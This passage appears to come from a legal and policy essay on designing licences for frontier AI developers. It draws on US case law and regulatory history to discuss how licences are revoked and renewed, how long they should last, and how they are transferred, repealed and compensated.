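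Reich wanted officials to revoke licences only as a last resort. If they revoked one for policy reasons and the holder had done nothing wrong, he thought compensation might be appropriate. He was mainly concerned about individuals whose livelihoods depended on officials, so his argument is weaker for a large AI company. David Super's later article *A New New Property* concludes that Reich's work led to fairer procedures but did not give people the security of real property.

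The Supreme Court's test of a legitimate claim to a benefit comes from *Board of Regents v. Roth*. A Wisconsin university hired David Roth for one year and did not rehire him. Stewart (1972) explained that the terms of the appointment protected Roth's job until 30 June 1969 and promised nothing afterwards. The result could have been different if the terms had promised renewal unless there was sufficient cause to refuse it.

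A two-year AI licence would therefore probably be protected for two years, and its renewal clause would determine what the developer could claim afterwards. Mark and Scher recommend licences that lapse unless the developer renews them, because an indefinite licence would create an indefinite entitlement.

An agency might also create a right to renewal by routinely renewing licences. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, a teacher had worked in Texas state colleges for ten years, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he should have a chance to prove that his college's practices amounted to a promise of continued employment. If an AI agency had renewed every licence for a decade, developers could make a similar argument. The statute should therefore say that past renewals create no right to another.

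### Notice and emergencies

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of what is wrong and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence. The agency can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

The same section also keeps a licence for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time. If an AI agency had too few examiners, its two-year licences could therefore last three years. The Export Control Reform Act excludes export licences from both protections.

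The Constitution may require a hearing as well. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. They expect an AI developer would usually be entitled to a hearing before it lost its licence. But in an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as it can when it seizes diseased food.

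Mark and Scher also advise regulators to document each violation. A developer that loses its licence could otherwise claim that officials had irrationally treated it worse than similar companies.

### NextWave and the unpaid licences

The FCC found it hard to take back licences even from a company that had not fully paid for them. In auctions reserved for smaller companies, NextWave won 63 mobile phone licences for about $4.74 billion and another 27 for about $123 million. It made a down payment and promised to pay the rest in instalments.

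To protect itself, the FCC took a security interest in the licences, much as a bank takes a mortgage on a house. It also wrote into each licence that failure to pay on time would automatically cancel the licence.

NextWave then struggled to raise money. According to a bankruptcy court, the licences in the larger group had lost more than three quarters of their value by the time the FCC issued them. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. It later offered to pay the remaining $4.3 billion at once, but the FCC replied that the licences had been void since NextWave missed a payment deadline in October 1998. The FCC sold them again in January 2001 for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *NextWave wins FCC court battle*.

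In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that NextWave could keep its licences (UPI, 2003). Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body from revoking a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel.

The FCC argued that it had a valid regulatory motive and that payment was a condition of the licence, not an ordinary debt. Scalia (2003) rejected both arguments in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*. He reasoned that agencies nearly always have some further motive for cancelling a licence, so an exception for regulatory motives would leave little of the rule. He also wrote that "a debt is a debt", even if paying it is a licence condition. He added that the Communications Act did not require the FCC to sell on credit or to cancel licences for late payment.

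While the lawsuits continued, the frequencies went unused. Carlson (2003), in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*, called them "long-fallow".

An AI agency that sold licences in instalments would face the same problem. The rule could also cover unpaid inspection fees, and it prevents an agency from refusing to renew a licence solely because the company has been bankrupt. Congress could exempt AI licences, but only expressly, as it did for several agricultural laws.

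The ruling does not protect an unsafe company. Stevens (2003), who agreed with the result in a separate opinion, wrote that the FCC could still cancel a bankrupt company's licence if the company failed to meet other conditions. If a bankrupt AI developer dismissed the staff who guarded its model weights, the agency could withdraw its licence for leaving the weights unprotected. The agency would need a security condition in the licence and evidence that the developer had broken it.

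### Taxi owners and new competitors

Licence holders also lose money when the government lets in more competitors. Chicago requires every taxi to have a medallion, but companies such as Uber began carrying passengers without one. In 2014 the city adopted lighter rules for these companies and let them set their own fares. Taxi owners sued, claiming the city had taken their property without compensation and treated them unequally.

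Writing for a federal appeals court in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago*, Posner (2016) rejected both claims. A medallion gave its owner the right to operate a taxi but not to keep other services out of the market, just as a coffee shop's licence does not let its owner stop a tea shop from opening. The city could regulate taxis and Uber differently because a passenger who hails a taxi usually knows nothing about the driver, whereas Uber's customers sign up in advance and see the driver's name and picture.

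On the same day, the court also ruled against taxi owners in *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs, Inc. v. City of Milwaukee* (Posner, 2016), a similar case in which the new competitors included taxi companies.

If other courts followed these rulings, a government that had licensed five AI developers could license a sixth without compensating the first five. It could also let developers of smaller models work under lighter rules. A developer that had paid $200 million for one of "only five" licences might still claim that the government had broken a promise, so the statute should reserve the right to raise the cap, as Chicago had done with its medallions.

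But Posner wrote that confiscating the medallions would have been different. A government can therefore raise a cap more easily than lower it. If new evidence showed that it was safe to license only three developers, not five, the government would have to cancel two valid licences and possibly pay compensation, or wait for them to expire. A cautious government should start with a low cap or issue short licences.

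### How long a licence should last

Short licences make it riskier for a developer to invest in a data centre. Suppose a developer needs five years to build and use one but has a two-year licence, with a 70 per cent chance of each renewal and no way to regain the licence once it is lost. The developer must renew twice, so it has a 49 per cent chance of keeping the licence for all five years.

It has the licence for the first two years, a 70 per cent chance of having it in the third and fourth, and a 49 per cent chance in the fifth. The expected licensed share of the period is (2 + 1.4 + 0.49) / 5, or 78 per cent. A longer term or a better chance of renewal changes the result:

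| Length of licence | Chance of each renewal | Expected licensed share | Chance of all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 70% | 78% | 49% |
| Three years | 70% | 88% | 70% |
| Two years | 90% | 92% | 81% |
| Five years | No renewal needed | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows the possible effect of a stated renewal test. The agency could promise to renew the licence of any developer that passed its inspections, reported incidents on time and met the current safety standard. If that raised the chance of renewal to 90 per cent, a two-year licence would give the developer more security than a three-year licence that officials could refuse to renew for vague reasons.

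The last column matters most for a project that earns nothing until it is finished. If such a project costs $1 billion and has a 49 per cent chance of being finished, the developer must expect to earn at least $2.04 billion on completion to break even on average. With an 81 per cent chance, the developer needs $1.23 billion.

A five-year licence is less secure if officials can revoke it easily. With a 10 per cent chance of revocation at the end of each year, the expected share of the five years that is licensed falls from 100 to 82 per cent, little better than under the original two-year licence.

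The regulator has its own reason to prefer short licences. If it could act only at renewal, a danger discovered at a random time would continue for an average of one year under a two-year licence and two and a half years under a five-year one. Even one year is too long, so the regulator needs the power to suspend a licence at any time for stated safety reasons. Once it has that power, it can issue longer licences without having to wait longer to act on a danger.

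American broadcasting licences now last longer and have clearer renewal tests. They lasted at most three years when Reich was writing and now last up to eight. Since 1996 the FCC has had to renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and has not broken the rules seriously or repeatedly. A rival can apply for the frequency only if the FCC first refuses to renew.

The same rule for capped AI licences would please investors, but the first five developers could keep their licences for decades while better newcomers waited. In Europe, the *Promoimpresa* ruling might prevent a state from offering it.

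### Resale, mergers and failing companies

If holders can sell their licences freely, some people will apply only to resell them, as many did in the cellular lotteries. A complete ban on sales, however, could leave licences with developers that cannot use them well because they have run out of money or lost their best engineers.

Many American licensing laws allow sales with official approval. Reich notes that the holder of a television licence could transfer it only with the FCC's permission. From 1962 to 1982 the FCC also generally required a hearing before an owner could sell a station it had held for less than three years. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent for any transfer of a reactor licence, including through the sale of control of the company that holds it.

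An AI statute should also cover changes of control, because a buyer can take over a company while the licence stays in the same name. Some winners of India's cancelled telephone licences, for example, made money by selling shares. The definition of control should include power over the company's board, model weights and safety staff, since a large investor or cloud supplier could gain that power without owning most of the shares.

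The buyer of a licence should have to pass the same tests as a new applicant. The agency should also have to approve or reject the sale by a deadline, perhaps 90 days, because a failing developer may lose its security staff while it waits.

Mergers are also a problem when the number of licences is capped. If two of five licensed developers merged, the new company would hold two licences. The agency could require it to return one and offer that licence to another qualified developer. Without such a rule, further mergers could reduce the five independent developers to three without any newcomer getting a chance at a licence.

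A tax on resale would discourage speculators. In the earlier example, up to 2,000 applicants would enter a lottery for a licence worth $100 million. If a winner had to give the government 90 per cent of the resale price, a speculator could keep only $10 million. Speculators would then stop entering once there were 200 applicants.

But the tax could prevent useful sales. A weak developer that expected to make $20 million by using the licence would refuse to sell it for $100 million if the tax left it only $10 million. The tax should therefore fall over time. The FCC has a similar rule for its small-business discounts. A winner that sells to a large company within five years must repay part of the discount, and the share it repays falls the longer it has held the licence.

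### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

A change of government can end a whole licensing system at once. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set quotas for chips, in its last week in office. Four months later, in May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would repeal the rule. It said in its press release, quoted by Harvard Law Review, that the rule "stifled American innovation". A company that had spent those months choosing data-centre sites to fit the quotas would have wasted much of its effort.

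The rule was easy to make, and later to repeal, partly because it rested on general powers over exports. These let the government repeal it without inviting public comment and with little risk of defeat in court.

The Diffusion Rule would have created a category for model weights in the export regulations. After its repeal, the Commerce Department had no obvious general rule to apply to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and instead used a letter to one company.

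How easily a government can end a restriction depends on its legal form:

| Legal form | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | The Commerce Department, immediately | The control on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days |
| Export rule | The Commerce Department, usually without public comment | The AI Diffusion Rule |
| Ordinary agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment and with reasons that a court can review | A 1977 rule on airbags and automatic seat belts |
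| Statute | Congress | The Communications Act of 1934 |

The Reagan administration tried to cancel the rule on airbags and seat belts in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had not given adequate reasons. An AI licensing rule would have similar protection under the Administrative Procedure Act. But if Congress granted the exemption that Mark and Scher want, the next government could use it to repeal the rule quickly.

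A statute is harder to repeal, but a president may choose not to enforce it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he sought a deal. He could do the same with a statute requiring AI licences. Developers that had paid for safety measures would then have to compete with others that had ignored the law.

### Making a licensing system last

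Congress could have an independent commission issue the licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members, no more than three from the same party, who serve five-year terms. One term ends each year, so a new president normally can't appoint a majority until the third year in office.

Fixed terms for AI commissioners would give developers security only if presidents let commissioners finish them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fixed terms may therefore give developers little security.

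Staggering the licences' expiry dates would limit how many a new government could award to its friends. If five licences lasted ten years each and one expired every two years, a president would normally decide only two in a four-year term. If they lasted two years, all five would come up for renewal twice in that term, so staggering would hardly help. Ten years is a long time in AI, so such long licences would be acceptable only if the agency could suspend a dangerous developer and update its safety conditions.

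A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This suits AI because a cap that makes sense today may be pointless in five years. But a law can lapse because legislators cannot agree, even if most of them want to keep it. A federal programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed this way in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but the Senate did not pass the renewal in time.

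The sunset clause would be safer if it applied only to the cap. If Congress then failed to act, every developer that passed the safety test could get a licence. If the whole law expired, developers would not need to pass a test.

Compensation would protect investors without preventing the government from changing its mind. In 2010 Germany's parliament extended the operating lives of nuclear power stations, but it reversed the extension the next year, after the Fukushima accident. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the closures in 2016 but ruled that the companies should be compensated for some of their losses, including investments made because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

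Mark and Scher leave open whether the US Constitution would require payment for restricting a model's release. An AI statute could settle much of this in advance. For example, if a developer paid $200 million for a four-year licence and the government withdrew it after one year for policy reasons, the statute could entitle the developer to $150 million back for the three unused years, but to nothing if it had broken its safety conditions.

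The hardest case is a developer that has obeyed every rule but whose model turns out to be dangerous. Refunding the unused part of the licence fee seems fair, but paying for lost profits would reward companies for building risky models. The refund should come from the Treasury rather than the agency's own budget, so that officials have no financial reason to leave the developer's licence in place.
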